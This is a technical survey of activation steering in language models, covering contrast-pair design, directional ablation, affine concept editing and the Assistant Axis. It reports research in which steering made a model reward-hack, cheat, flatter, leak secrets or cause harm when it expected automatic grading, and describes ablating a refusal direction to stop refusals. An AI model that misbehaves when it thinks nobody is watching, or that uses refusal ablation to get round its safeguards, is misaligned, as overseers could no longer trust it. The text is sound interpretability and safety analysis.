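Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, measured what happens when the answer letters don't cancel in the subtraction. They built vectors from descriptions of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in its setting, always labelled A, B and C in that order. They read the activations just before the model produced its answer letter. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed the labels on new questions. With the original labels, steering raised the target answer's log-likelihood relative to the alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, steering still favoured the old target *letter* by 3.00, but the score for the target *meaning*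 fell by 0.33. The vectors mostly controlled the letter, but a researcher who tested only the original labels would have concluded that they controlled a social judgement.

The problem varies by task. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors again tracked the letters overall. When the labels were "bad", "OK" and "good", the vectors tracked the meaning more closely.

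An average can also hide how much a vector's effect varies. In their comparison of seven prompt forms, Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of test answers away from the intended behaviour, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering. But the differences can also point in similar directions because of something other than the intended behaviour. Gao and colleagues' fixed labels, for example, would have made them similar because of a letter.

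### Persona vectors: opposing instructions

Character traits are hard to capture in the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method for extracting vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts. Given a trait and its description, the pipeline writes prompts that elicit opposing behaviours. The vector is the activations on responses with the trait minus those on responses without it. The researchers tested the vectors by steering two open models, and the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts.

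Other researchers have since reused the procedure. *Persona Matters* (2026) asks a model the same 20 questions under two instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that elicits its opposite, then averages the activations over the tokens of each response. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses 40 questions with three responses each and has a second model score every response for the trait and for coherence.

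The reference in this method is the text a model writes when told to suppress a trait, which may differ from its ordinary replies. The difference may be small for evil, because ordinary replies are rarely evil, but it could be large for sycophancy. A model told not to flatter may become harsh, and the vector would then run from harshness to flattery, with ordinary politeness somewhere in between. The instructions may also change the length and tone of the responses, and averaging over the response tokens includes those changes in the vector.

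*PERSONA* (2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the trait-promoting and trait-suppressing instructions, and found that the vectors worked with instructions from several models. This suggests that the method doesn't depend heavily on exact wording. But every model was asked to write a suppressing instruction, so the test doesn't show how well a neutral one would have worked.

### Why neutral and opposite references give different vectors

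*Selective Steering* (2026) uses the same difference-in-means formula as these methods but defines the negative set as prompts in which the feature is absent. To see what this changes, let $\mu_+$, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations on target, neutral and opposite texts, and write

$$a = \mu_+ - \mu_0, \qquad b = \mu_- - \mu_0, \qquad \mu_+ - \mu_- = a - b$$

Target minus neutral is $a$, the difference between texts with the concept and texts without it. Target minus opposite is $a - b$, the difference between the two extremes. The two vectors are parallel only if the three averages lie on one line. They don't in the two-dimensional example from the first section, where target minus matched neutral is (0.5, 3) and target minus opposite is (3, 6), so the two directions differ by 17 degrees.

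The gap can be much wider when the extremes share something that neutral text lacks, such as the emotional intensity of love and hate. That intensity is in both $a$ and $b$, so it cancels in $a - b$. This is good for a researcher who wants kinder text, but bad for one who wants more emotional text, whether loving or hateful.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) tested this with sentiment. The positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones, where it suppressed the sentiment the prompt called for. The reversed vector had a win ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts and 0.21 on positive ones, so neither vector strengthened sentiment in general.

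### What matching removes

Whether the reference prompt is neutral or opposite, the two prompts should ideally differ only in the concept. Many contrast pairs in current use differ in much more. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. These prompts also differ in medium and audience, and probably in length. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses more carefully matched pairs, with 200 per personality trait, each matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

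Matching removes such confounds, but it also removes any part of the signal that varies with them. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for anger and collects angry complaints about late deliveries, which express anger with strength 5, while calm complaints express it with strength 3 and recipes don't express it at all. Subtracting the recipes leaves all 5 units of anger plus a large difference in topic, whereas subtracting the calm complaints removes the topic but leaves only 2 units of anger.

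A shorter vector isn't a problem in itself, since a larger multiplier makes up for it. The trouble is that a larger multiplier also amplifies noise. With $n$ pairs, noise of typical size $\sigma$ in each activation, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the noise in the two halves of a pair, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\alpha - \beta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}}$$

For recipes, $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both zero. Matching therefore improves the ratio only if $1 - \beta/\alpha$ is greater than $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which in this example requires a correlation above 0.84. Below that, the matched vector is noisier but still free of the topic difference. More matched pairs would reduce the noise, but more data would not remove the topic difference from the unmatched vector.

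Matching prompts by topic can also fail. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reports that on one small model, topic-matched harmless prompts produced a refusal direction with no measurable effect on behaviour.

### Automatic and human graders

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (September 2026) shows how much can depend on the negative half of a pair. The results aren't settled, because the study is an early research update about one vector in one fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and the follow-ups are informal comments.

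The researchers wrote 270 contrast pairs. Each contained a task, such as a simple coding problem, and a note about grading. The note in one half of the pair said the answer would be graded automatically, and the note in the other said a human would evaluate it. The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the model began to write, subtracted the human half from the automatic half, and averaged the differences. Then they added the resulting vector at layer 36 at every position while the model worked on other tasks.

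One agentic scenario gave the model a chance to cause a man's death, another to leak company secrets, and a third to commit blackmail. In the first two, steering towards automatic grading made the model misbehave more often, and steering towards human grading made it misbehave less often. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards automatic grading made it misbehave slightly less often, and steering towards human grading had no effect.

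The other tests mostly fit the same pattern:

- In Machiavelli, a set of text adventure games, automatic-grader steering increased killing, physical harm and power-seeking. It reduced deception and manipulation.
- On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it lowered the score. The model sometimes reasoned that a popular falsehood was probably the expected answer to a trivia question.
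- In a chess task where the model can cheat by editing the game files, human-grader steering made it play fairly more often. Automatic-grader steering made it think about cheating more but not cheat more.
- On questions about personality, automatic-grader steering made its answers less agreeable and more Machiavellian.

However, human-grader steering increased sycophancy on three benchmarks and cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks. In the coding tasks, the model usually explained at length what it had done, so the researchers suspect it was acting as if a user would read the explanation, which would make the cheating less harmful.

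#### What the researchers and commenters make of it

The researchers had argued earlier that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can leave a model with an aligned persona in some contexts and a reward-hacking persona in contexts that resemble automatically graded training. They see these results as evidence for that view. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the vector only changes which answers the model expects to be rewarded. This would explain the trivia answers and might explain the drop in deception, since an automatic grader is hard to deceive. But it is unclear why a grading script would reward killing someone, so they favour a broader shift in persona.

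Commenters suggested other interpretations. Qwen's training may have linked the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour, so that moving away from it produces the reverse. The vector may mainly make the model more robotic, and any contrast between people and machines would do the same. Or the model may take automatic grading to mean that nothing real is at stake, and so treat each scenario as a game. The researchers also allow for something like this last possibility, as one form a persona shift could take.

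#### Replacing one side with no statement

To test the idea about the word "human", the researchers built two more vectors from the same tasks. One contrasted the note about a human grader with no note, and the other contrasted the note about an automatic grader with no note. If the prompts without a note are the neutral set in the notation above, the automatic-grader contrast is $a$, the human-grader contrast is $b$, and the study's original vector is $a - b$.

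Steering towards the human grader with $b$ reduced misbehaviour in the agentic scenarios, as the original vector did, but steering away with $-b$ did not increase misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that the harm comes mostly from the automatic side of the original contrast.

The results from Machiavelli were less clear. Steering towards the human grader with $b$ reduced physical harm, and perhaps the game score, the only trends it shared with the original vector. Killing and power-seeking didn't drop as they had with the original vector, suffering increased at the stronger setting, and deception fell, whereas the original vector had raised it. Steering away from the human grader produced none of the original's increases in killing, power-seeking and suffering, although the researchers note that steering harder might have produced them.

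The geometry weakens their conclusion somewhat. They report that $a$ and $b$ have similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8, perhaps because both contain a component for "someone will grade this". If the lengths are exactly equal, the cosine between $-b$ and the original vector is

$$\frac{-b \cdot (a-b)}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert a-b \rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{2}} \approx 0.32$$

Steering with $-b$ then mostly pushes activations towards "nobody mentioned grading". It moves them only about a third as far along the original vector as steering with an equally large copy of that vector would, so it may have been too weak. Steering with $a$ would test the automatic side directly, but the researchers report no results for it.

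#### Who grades and what they reward

One commenter noticed that the original notes differ in two ways. The script checks whether an answer is correct, while the person judges how good it is overall. The pairs therefore vary both the grader and the grading criterion. To separate the two, the commenter wrote notes for all four combinations and ran them on 48 tasks. With M and H for machine and human, and C and Q for correctness and quality, the two directions are

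$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\right], \qquad k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\right]$$

The grader direction $e$ averages over both criteria, and the criterion direction $k$ averages over both graders. Their sum is $MC - HQ$, the contrast in the original study. The commenter's version of that contrast had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original vector, so the reconstruction is close but not exact.

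| Contrast | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|
| Correctness minus quality ($k$) | 0.76 |
| Machine grader minus human grader ($e$) | 0.66 |
| Machine minus human, with no grading | 0.54 |
| Mechanical minus warm style | 0.34 |
| Benchmark minus real-world task | 0.27 |
| Ruthless minus ethical | 0.02 |
| Exploiting loopholes minus cooperating | 0.01 |
| Automatic-grader note minus no note | 0.00 |

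The name "automated grading" therefore describes only part of the vector. Slightly more of it concerns whether the answer has to be exactly right.

The commenter then steered with each direction after removing its overlap with the other. The table gives results at a strength of 0.1, first for steering towards the human or quality side, then for steering towards the machine or correctness side. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model pursues a stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

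| Test | Original vector | Grader only | Criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a death | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.72 | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Leaking secrets | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.72 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.92 |
| Reward-hacking gap | 13 to 23 | 12 to 23 | 18 to 15 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.870 to 0.823 | 0.870 to 0.838 | 0.848 to 0.842 |

The harmful acts depended on the criterion, while reward hacking and most of the change in truthfulness depended on the grader. The personality changes were mixed. At a strength of 0.3, the grader-only vector raised the power-seeking score from 19 to 42 and the criterion-only vector lowered it to 13, but both made the model less agreeable. The original vector left the Machiavellianism score at 34, so it didn't reproduce the increase in the study.

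The samples are small. Every rate for the harmful acts is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per rate and a standard error of about 0.09 on the difference between two rates. The criterion's effect on leaking is much larger than that error, but its effect on causing a death is less certain. The commenter trusts the agentic results only at the lower strength, because at a strength of 0.3 even a random vector shifted them by more than 40 points.

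If the split holds up, it changes what the study is about. A model that becomes more dangerous when it expects a script to grade it suggests a problem with automated training environments. If the danger instead increases when only exact correctness counts, that suggests a problem with the reward, which a human grader could also use. The no-statement follow-up can't distinguish these explanations, because it removes both the note about a human and the note about overall quality.

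The last row of the cosine table is also relevant to that follow-up. Adding the automatic-grader note to a plain prompt didn't move activations along the original vector. A plain prompt already sits at the same point along it as an automatically graded one, and only the human-grader note moves it. Steering a plain prompt "towards automatic grading" therefore pushes it past the average automatically graded prompt. This fits poorly with the conclusion that the harm comes from the automatic side.

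It is compatible with the reported cosine of 0.8 if $a$ is about a fifth shorter than $b$. But then $-b$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the original vector, so a weak push is a less convincing explanation for why $-b$ failed to cause harm. The commenter used different tasks and wordings, so the two sets of measurements may not fit together exactly.

The near-zero cosines with ruthlessness and loophole-seeking are only weak evidence about behaviour, though the commenter takes them to rule out a bad disposition in the vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. A vector that isn't aligned with the "ruthless" direction can still make a model act ruthlessly through its effect on later layers.

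### Testing a contrast before naming it

A researcher can catch many of these problems by writing several negative prompts for the same target. For a grader vector, these might describe a human grader, an unspecified grader and no grader. The researcher can then compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity and steer with each one at the same length. If only one negative prompt gives the effect, the vector's name should include that contrast, as in "automatic rather than human grading".

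When the two sides of a pair differ in more than one way, it helps to vary one factor at a time, as the commenter did. With two factors this takes four sets of prompts. It also allows a check on whether the factors combine simply, by computing the interaction

$$MC - MQ - HC + HQ$$

which would be zero if the effect of the criterion were the same for both graders. In the commenter's data its cosine with the original vector was only 0.12, so treating the vector as a sum of two parts was reasonable. Answer letters and row order count as factors too, and cheap ones to vary.

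The last check is to steer with both signs of the vector. A change that appears under one sign only, or in the same direction under both, needs a different explanation from one that reverses. If $s(+1)$, $s(0)$ and $s(-1)$ are the behaviour's scores with the vector added, absent and subtracted, the result splits into

$$D = \frac{s(+1) - s(-1)}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{s(+1) + s(-1)}{2} - s(0)$$

$D$ is the part that reverses when the sign changes, and $S$ is the part that stays the same. The table applies this split to Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice scores for Llama 2 13B Chat.

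| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | $D$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.07, but adding it also lowered the score, by nearly half as much. A test of subtraction alone would have made the vector look successful. When GPT-4 rated open-ended answers, adding the vector did raise sycophancy and subtracting it lowered it, so the failure may come from the multiple-choice test and not from the contrast used to build the vector.

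A direction built by subtraction sometimes has the wrong sign for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that align with examples of a concept but suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. Such a vector would seem to work as a detector, and the subtraction used to build it would not reveal the problem.

The choice of reference also affects what reversing the vector should do. *Persona Non Grata* reverses its vector for high conscientiousness to get one for low conscientiousness, which is reasonable because the texts it subtracted were low-conscientiousness sentences. Reversing a vector built against a neutral reference should weaken the concept, but it has no particular reason to produce the opposite. The human end of the human-grader vector $b$ promotes words about criticism and quality, while the other end promotes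 common Chinese tokens with no apparent theme.

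## Removing or setting a behaviour: where zero lies

Once researchers have a direction, they can either push activations along it by a fixed amount or move every activation to a chosen position on it. Pushing doesn't require a zero. With $r$ as the vector and $c$ as the strength,

$$x' = x + c\,r$$

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation equally far, so an offset that all activations share doesn't affect the push. But where an activation ends up depends on where it started. Marshall and colleagues call a steering method *standardised* if fixing its strength also fixes how strongly the model shows the behaviour, whatever the prompt. Addition isn't standardised, because the activation for a prompt that already evokes the behaviour ends up further along the behaviour's direction than the activation for one that doesn't.

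*Directional ablation* does fix the end point. If $u$ is $r$ scaled to length 1,

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$$

Projecting out the behaviour direction $u$ sets every activation's coordinate along $u$ to 0, so the method uses the zero vector as its reference for "behaviour absent". Like zero ablation of a whole component, the method depends on the origin. If all activations share an offset, it removes the part of that offset along $u$ as well as any trace of the behaviour.

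### Affine concept editing

Marshall and colleagues proposed *affine concept editing* to correct this. They start by choosing a reference point $x_0$ and writing an activation as the reference plus a displacement, $x = x_0 + \Delta x$. They then remove the part of the displacement that lies along $u$ and leave the reference as it was:

$$x' = x_0 + \Delta x - (u \cdot \Delta x)\,u = x - (u \cdot x)\,u + (u \cdot x_0)\,u$$

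The first two terms on the right are directional ablation, and the last term adds back the reference's coordinate along $u$. The rest of $x_0$ cancels, so this coordinate is the only part of the reference that affects the edit.

For the reference they use $\mu_0$, the average activation on examples without the behaviour. They also want a dial that turns the behaviour on, so they add a multiple of $r$:

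$$x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u + (u \cdot \mu_0)\,u + \alpha\, r$$

In affine concept editing, $\alpha = 0$ should give activations that match, on average, the examples without the behaviour, whose mean is $\mu_0$, and $\alpha = 1$ should match the examples with it, whose mean is $\mu_+$. The second condition fixes the length of the vector $r$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 must move the activations along $u$ from $u \cdot \mu_0$ to $u \cdot \mu_+$, so $r$ has to be the full difference $\mu_+ - \mu_0$, without rescaling. A strength of 0 therefore sets the behaviour to its average level in the examples without it, whereas in plain addition it leaves the model unchanged and the behaviour at whatever level the prompt produced.

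### Ordinary prompts at 8, target prompts at 12

Suppose ordinary prompts average 8 along some direction and prompts that evoke the behaviour average 12. The table shows the two averages after each operation.

| Operation | Ordinary prompts | Target prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 |
| Subtract the gap between the classes (4) | 4 | 8 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Directional ablation, then add the gap | 4 | 4 |
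| Affine editing to the ordinary level | 8 | 8 |
| Affine editing to the target level | 12 | 12 |

Suppose the coordinate averages 8 on ordinary prompts, where the behaviour is off, and 12 on prompts where it is on. Setting the coordinate to 0 moves ordinary prompts by an average of 8, twice the gap between the classes, and away from the target. The data don't show how the later layers would respond to a value of 0. Setting the coordinate to 8 doesn't change the ordinary average, though individual prompts still move a little, for example from 7 or 9 to 8.

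The fourth row shows a common way to switch a behaviour back on after removing it. Here it moves both groups to 4, further from the target level than ordinary prompts were originally.

Directional ablation and affine editing to the ordinary level differ by the same vector, $(u \cdot \mu_0)\,u$, for every activation. They are identical if ordinary activations average 0 along the direction, and nearly identical if

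$$\frac{|u \cdot \mu_0|}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

is small. In the example this ratio is 2. It can be small even in a model whose activations are all far from the zero vector, as long as the offset is nearly at right angles to the direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the mean, so an offset ten times as long as the gap would give a ratio of only about 0.16. A difference in means isn't a random direction, and nothing guarantees that it avoids the offset, but this may be why zero often turns out to be good enough.

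### Evidence from refusal

Marshall and colleagues tested their method, affine editing, on refusal in ten open models, with another language model judging whether each answer was a refusal. Affine editing standardised the behaviour better than addition did, including in models where no method fully controlled it. However, this result is little evidence of where zero lies, since addition doesn't use a zero.

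The relevant result comes from one of the ten models, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network (it carries a running summary from token to token) rather than a transformer. Directional ablation made it produce nonsense, while affine editing left its text coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that removing the whole component was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. We would expect this from the ratio above if the model's ordinary activations lie far from 0 along the direction, but the evidence comes from a single, unusual model.

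The standardisation was also imperfect, since giving an activation the average coordinate of one class didn't reliably produce that class's behaviour. The two kinds of prompt therefore still differed somewhat after the edit. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that the edit may leave some of the information behind. Choosing a good zero along one direction doesn't fully determine what the model does.

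Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had much better results with the zero vector. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction whose removal by directional ablation largely stopped refusals. In an online discussion before the paper appeared, Arditi explained that most harmless prompts have a coordinate of about 0 along this direction, while harmful prompts have a strongly positive one. The average coordinate for ordinary prompts is therefore close to zero in these models, and adding it back after ablation would change almost nothing.

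The same fact explains another of Arditi's observations, that ablation worked much better than subtracting the vector. Suppose the two averages are 0 and 4 instead of 8 and 12. Subtracting the gap takes ordinary prompts to −4, where activations rarely fall, while ablation leaves them at 0. With averages of 8 and 12, subtraction has the advantage because it moves every activation by 4, while ablation moves them by 8 or more. So the operation that works better in one set of models may not work better in models with a different offset.

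Arditi's rough explanation is that some features act like switches, with an off position, and others like scales. Refusal would be a switch, while sentiment would be a scale from very bad to very good, and steering works in both directions. "Absent" is harder to define on a scale. The midpoint between good and bad, the average activation on ordinary text and the zero vector could be three different points, so a researcher who wants to "remove sentiment" has to choose one.

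*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), comes close to a direct comparison of directional ablation and affine editing across many models and behaviours. It applies both to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with directions built by difference in means, and finds them the two most effective methods for changing refusal and bias. But its version of directional ablation edits the activations at many points in the network, while its version of affine editing edits them at only one, so a difference in their scores could come from either the choice of zero or the number of edits. Isolating the effect of the zero would require running the same code with and without the restored term.

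### Erasing a concept and switching it off

There is also a theoretical case for using zero. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that, of all the affine maps that erase a concept, directional ablation moves the activations by the smallest average squared distance, if the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Erasing a concept here means leaving no covariance between the activations and the concept's label, so a linear predictor of the label can do no better than a constant guess.

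Real activations meet neither condition. The general solution comes from an earlier method called LEACE. For a single yes-or-no concept and activations with mean $\mu$ and invertible covariance $\Sigma$, it reduces to

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot r}\, r, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} r$$

If $\mu$ is zero and $\Sigma$ is the identity, this is directional ablation. Otherwise, unlike directional ablation, it measures each activation from the mean and sets how far to move it using $w$, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. *LEACE* (2023) points out that orthogonal projection, which directional ablation uses, is generally not the least disturbing option even when the mean is zero.

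The mean in this formula is taken over the whole dataset, not just the ordinary examples. In the example, with equal numbers of ordinary and target prompts, it would be 10. Setting every activation to the same value erases the difference between the groups, so the choice of value only affects how far activations move. Ignoring the spread within each group, the average squared movement is 4 for a value of 10, 8 for a value of 8, and 104 for a value of 0. Using 10 therefore disturbs activations least, but it gives ordinary prompts more of the behaviour than they had before. That is fine for hiding information from a classifier, but not for switching a behaviour off. The two goals need different zeros, although the difference is small if target prompts are rare. With one target prompt in ten, the overall mean is 8.4, close to the ordinary mean of 8.

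Gaintseva and colleagues also analyse an operation meant to swap a concept for its opposite, by subtracting twice the component along the direction:

$$x' = x - 2(u \cdot x)\,u$$

This reflects activations through zero, so it sends 8 to −8 and 12 to −12, and neither group ends up where the other was. Their general solution reflects through the overall mean, which swaps 8 and 12 if the groups are equally large. If only one prompt in ten is a target prompt, it sends 8 to 8.8 and 12 to 4.8. The covariance with the label reverses, as their theorem requires, but the groups don't trade places. Swapping them requires reflecting through the midpoint between them, 10, whatever their sizes.

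However, a smaller disturbance doesn't necessarily mean better steering. When Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE on refusal in preliminary experiments, it didn't improve standardisation and often made it worse.

### Moving the zero or changing the direction

There are two ways to make ordinary activations average 0 along a direction. Affine concept editing keeps the direction and moves the zero to the ordinary mean. The alternative is to keep the zero vector as the reference and remove from the direction whatever part of it points along the ordinary mean:

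$$\tilde u = u - (u \cdot m)\, m, \qquad m = \frac{\mu_0}{\lVert \mu_0 \rVert}$$

The result, rescaled to length 1, is at right angles to $\mu_0$, so directional ablation along it leaves the ordinary average in place.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the matched neutral texts averaged (11.5, 2) and the target texts (12, 5), which gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 with the true concept. The neutral texts still average 3.9 along that direction, while the gap between the groups is only 3.0, so directional ablation would move neutral texts further than the whole gap. Moving the zero to 3.9 fixes this and keeps the full gap. Correcting the direction instead changes it from (0.16, 0.99) to (−0.17, 0.99) and reduces the gap slightly, to 2.9.

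The two corrections have the same effect on the ordinary average but can affect individual texts differently. For example, a neutral activation might point in the same direction as the average but be 20% longer. Measured from the moved zero, it appears to have too much of the concept, so the edit pushes it back by a quarter of the gap. Along the corrected direction, its coordinate is 0, so the edit doesn't move it.

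Layer normalisation largely discards such differences in length, so they are plausibly meaningless, and if they are, correcting the direction is cleaner. But if the concept lies partly along the mean, the correction removes that part of it. The correction also depends on the origin, because the mean only has a direction relative to the zero vector. Dang and Ngo (2026) show in *Centered Ablation* that the two corrections nearly agree when the direction overlaps little with the ordinary mean and diverge as the overlap grows.

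### The default persona as the reference

Sometimes the aim is to keep a model in its normal state rather than remove a particular behaviour, which requires a reference for "normal". *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the persona that a chat model adopts by default. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 240 questions both as themselves and as each of 275 characters, such as consultants, bards and ghosts. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations over responses that a judge model rated as fully in character. They then subtracted the mean of these averages from the mean activation on the default responses, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

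Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, such as a debugger with a human name and a decade of experience. Steering towards it made them harder to jailbreak by assigning them a persona. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

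To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues introduced *activation capping*. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the threshold,

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If an activation's coordinate is above $\tau$, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the coordinate is below $\tau$, the formula raises it to exactly $\tau$. Replacing the minimum with a maximum turns this floor into a ceiling. In the 8-and-12 example, a ceiling at 8 would lower a target prompt from 12 to 8 and an ordinary prompt from 9 to 8, but leave an ordinary prompt at 7 unchanged. Affine editing would move all three. Capping treats a range as normal instead of a point, so it changes fewer activations.

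They set the threshold using 912,000 responses in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters. Of the four percentiles they tried, the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks. Because they chose the settings by this trade-off, the reported reduction is probably slightly too high.

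Lu and colleagues note that the 25th percentile is also roughly where the average default response falls. This makes it a strict floor. If default responses are spread evenly around their average, about half of them lie below it, so capping changes those as well as abnormal activations. The benchmarks suggest that this does little harm.

### Whether a trained persona can be neutral

A reference can be normal for a model without being neutral. Lu and colleagues located the default persona among the characters by measuring how close it came to either end of their range, where 0 is an end and 0.5 is the middle. On nine of the ten main components the distance was between 0.27 and 0.50. On the component that the Assistant Axis closely follows, it was 0.03. So the default persona is fairly central in most respects but extreme in the one that the axis measures. (This is hard to reconcile with its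 place at the 25th percentile of responses, unless the percentiles count down from the Assistant end.)

Holding a model at the Assistant end also gives it a particular personality, so this reference is not neutral. The traits most closely associated with that end include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", while those at the other end include "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had no assistant training, towards the Assistant end and asked them to complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models then described supportive, professional work more often and a religious or spiritual purpose less often.

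Distance from the reference isn't a measure of harm. Across role-playing prompts, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers to a later question ($r$ between 0.39 and 0.52). Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping also preserves any flaw that training has given the default persona. Lu and colleagues warn that a carelessly built persona could carry unwanted associations.

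One response is to claim less about the reference point. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from Assistant and role-play activations, but uses it only to measure how far an intervention moves the model between the two, not as the one true Assistant direction. This measurement requires the default persona to stay fixed, but not to be neutral.

Whether it is a *special* reference is a separate question, which G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model took on various personas, read short summaries and judged whether it had written them. G. tried to predict these judgements from how much less uncertain the model was about a text as persona $e$ than as a reference persona $X$:

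$$\Delta H_X = H_X(\text{text}) - H_e(\text{text})$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the text. G. tried 23 personas as $X$. For distinctive personas such as a pirate or a dragon, the Assistant was among the three best references in seven of eight cases. For personas that resemble the Assistant, such as a librarian, it ranked between 15th and 22nd.

The poor ranking is partly a result of the choice of reference. If $e$ is almost the same as $X$, then $\Delta H_X$ is close to zero for every text and can't predict anything. The same would happen with a librarian as the reference for a professor. A default persona is therefore a reasonable reference for large departures from it but a weak one for small shifts, which may be the ones a developer most wants to detect.

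The default persona also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built an Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Noise explains only a small part of these differences, since two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.62 despite its abundant text.

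Yoo and colleagues then measured the model's default state in each language against a cap calibrated on English. The cap is meant to leave normal behaviour unchanged, but on average it would do so only in English, the one language whose default state lay above the threshold. In the other 30 languages, capping would shift the default state itself, and the shift would be largest in the languages with the least web text.

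They interpret the low readings as a sign that the default state in these languages is closer to role-play, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often in them. But the readings could also be low because of other differences between the languages. Each language has its own average activation, as the language vectors of Cegin and colleagues illustrate, and if part of that average lies along the English axis, it lowers the readings for default and role-playing responses alike. The model could then be as firmly in its default persona in Swahili as in English, and its readings would still fall below the cap. Comparing each language's default state with its own role-playing average along the same axis would separate the two explanations. Either way, the cap would need recalibrating for each language.

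## Replacing a component: zero, mean, resampled or optimal values

Directional ablation changes one coordinate of an activation. To find out what an attention head or MLP layer contributes, researchers replace its entire output and measure how the model's predictions change. The replacement should carry no information about the input, but each of the usual choices has a flaw. Later layers may never receive a zero output in normal operation. The average output is closer to normal, but the component may never produce it either. The output on another input is a normal value, but it carries information about that input.

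### The available replacements

Li and Janson set out the main options in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Let $h(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, let $M(x)$ be the model's prediction, and let $M(x, a)$ be its prediction when a researcher puts $a$ in place of $h(x)$ and leaves the rest of the model alone. The component's importance is then the average distance between the two predictions, which they call the ablation loss gap:

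$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

For language models, $L$ is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Ablation | Value in place of $h(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(X')]$ | How much depends on the way the output varies around its average? |
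| Resample | $h(X')$, with $X'$ drawn independently of $x$ | What happens if the output carries information about a different input? |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a prompt matched to $x$ | How much depends on the detail that differs between the two prompts? |
| Noise | $h(x)$ plus random noise | How sensitive are the predictions to a disturbance here? |
| Optimal | The constant that makes $\Delta$ smallest | How well could the model do with no information from this component? |

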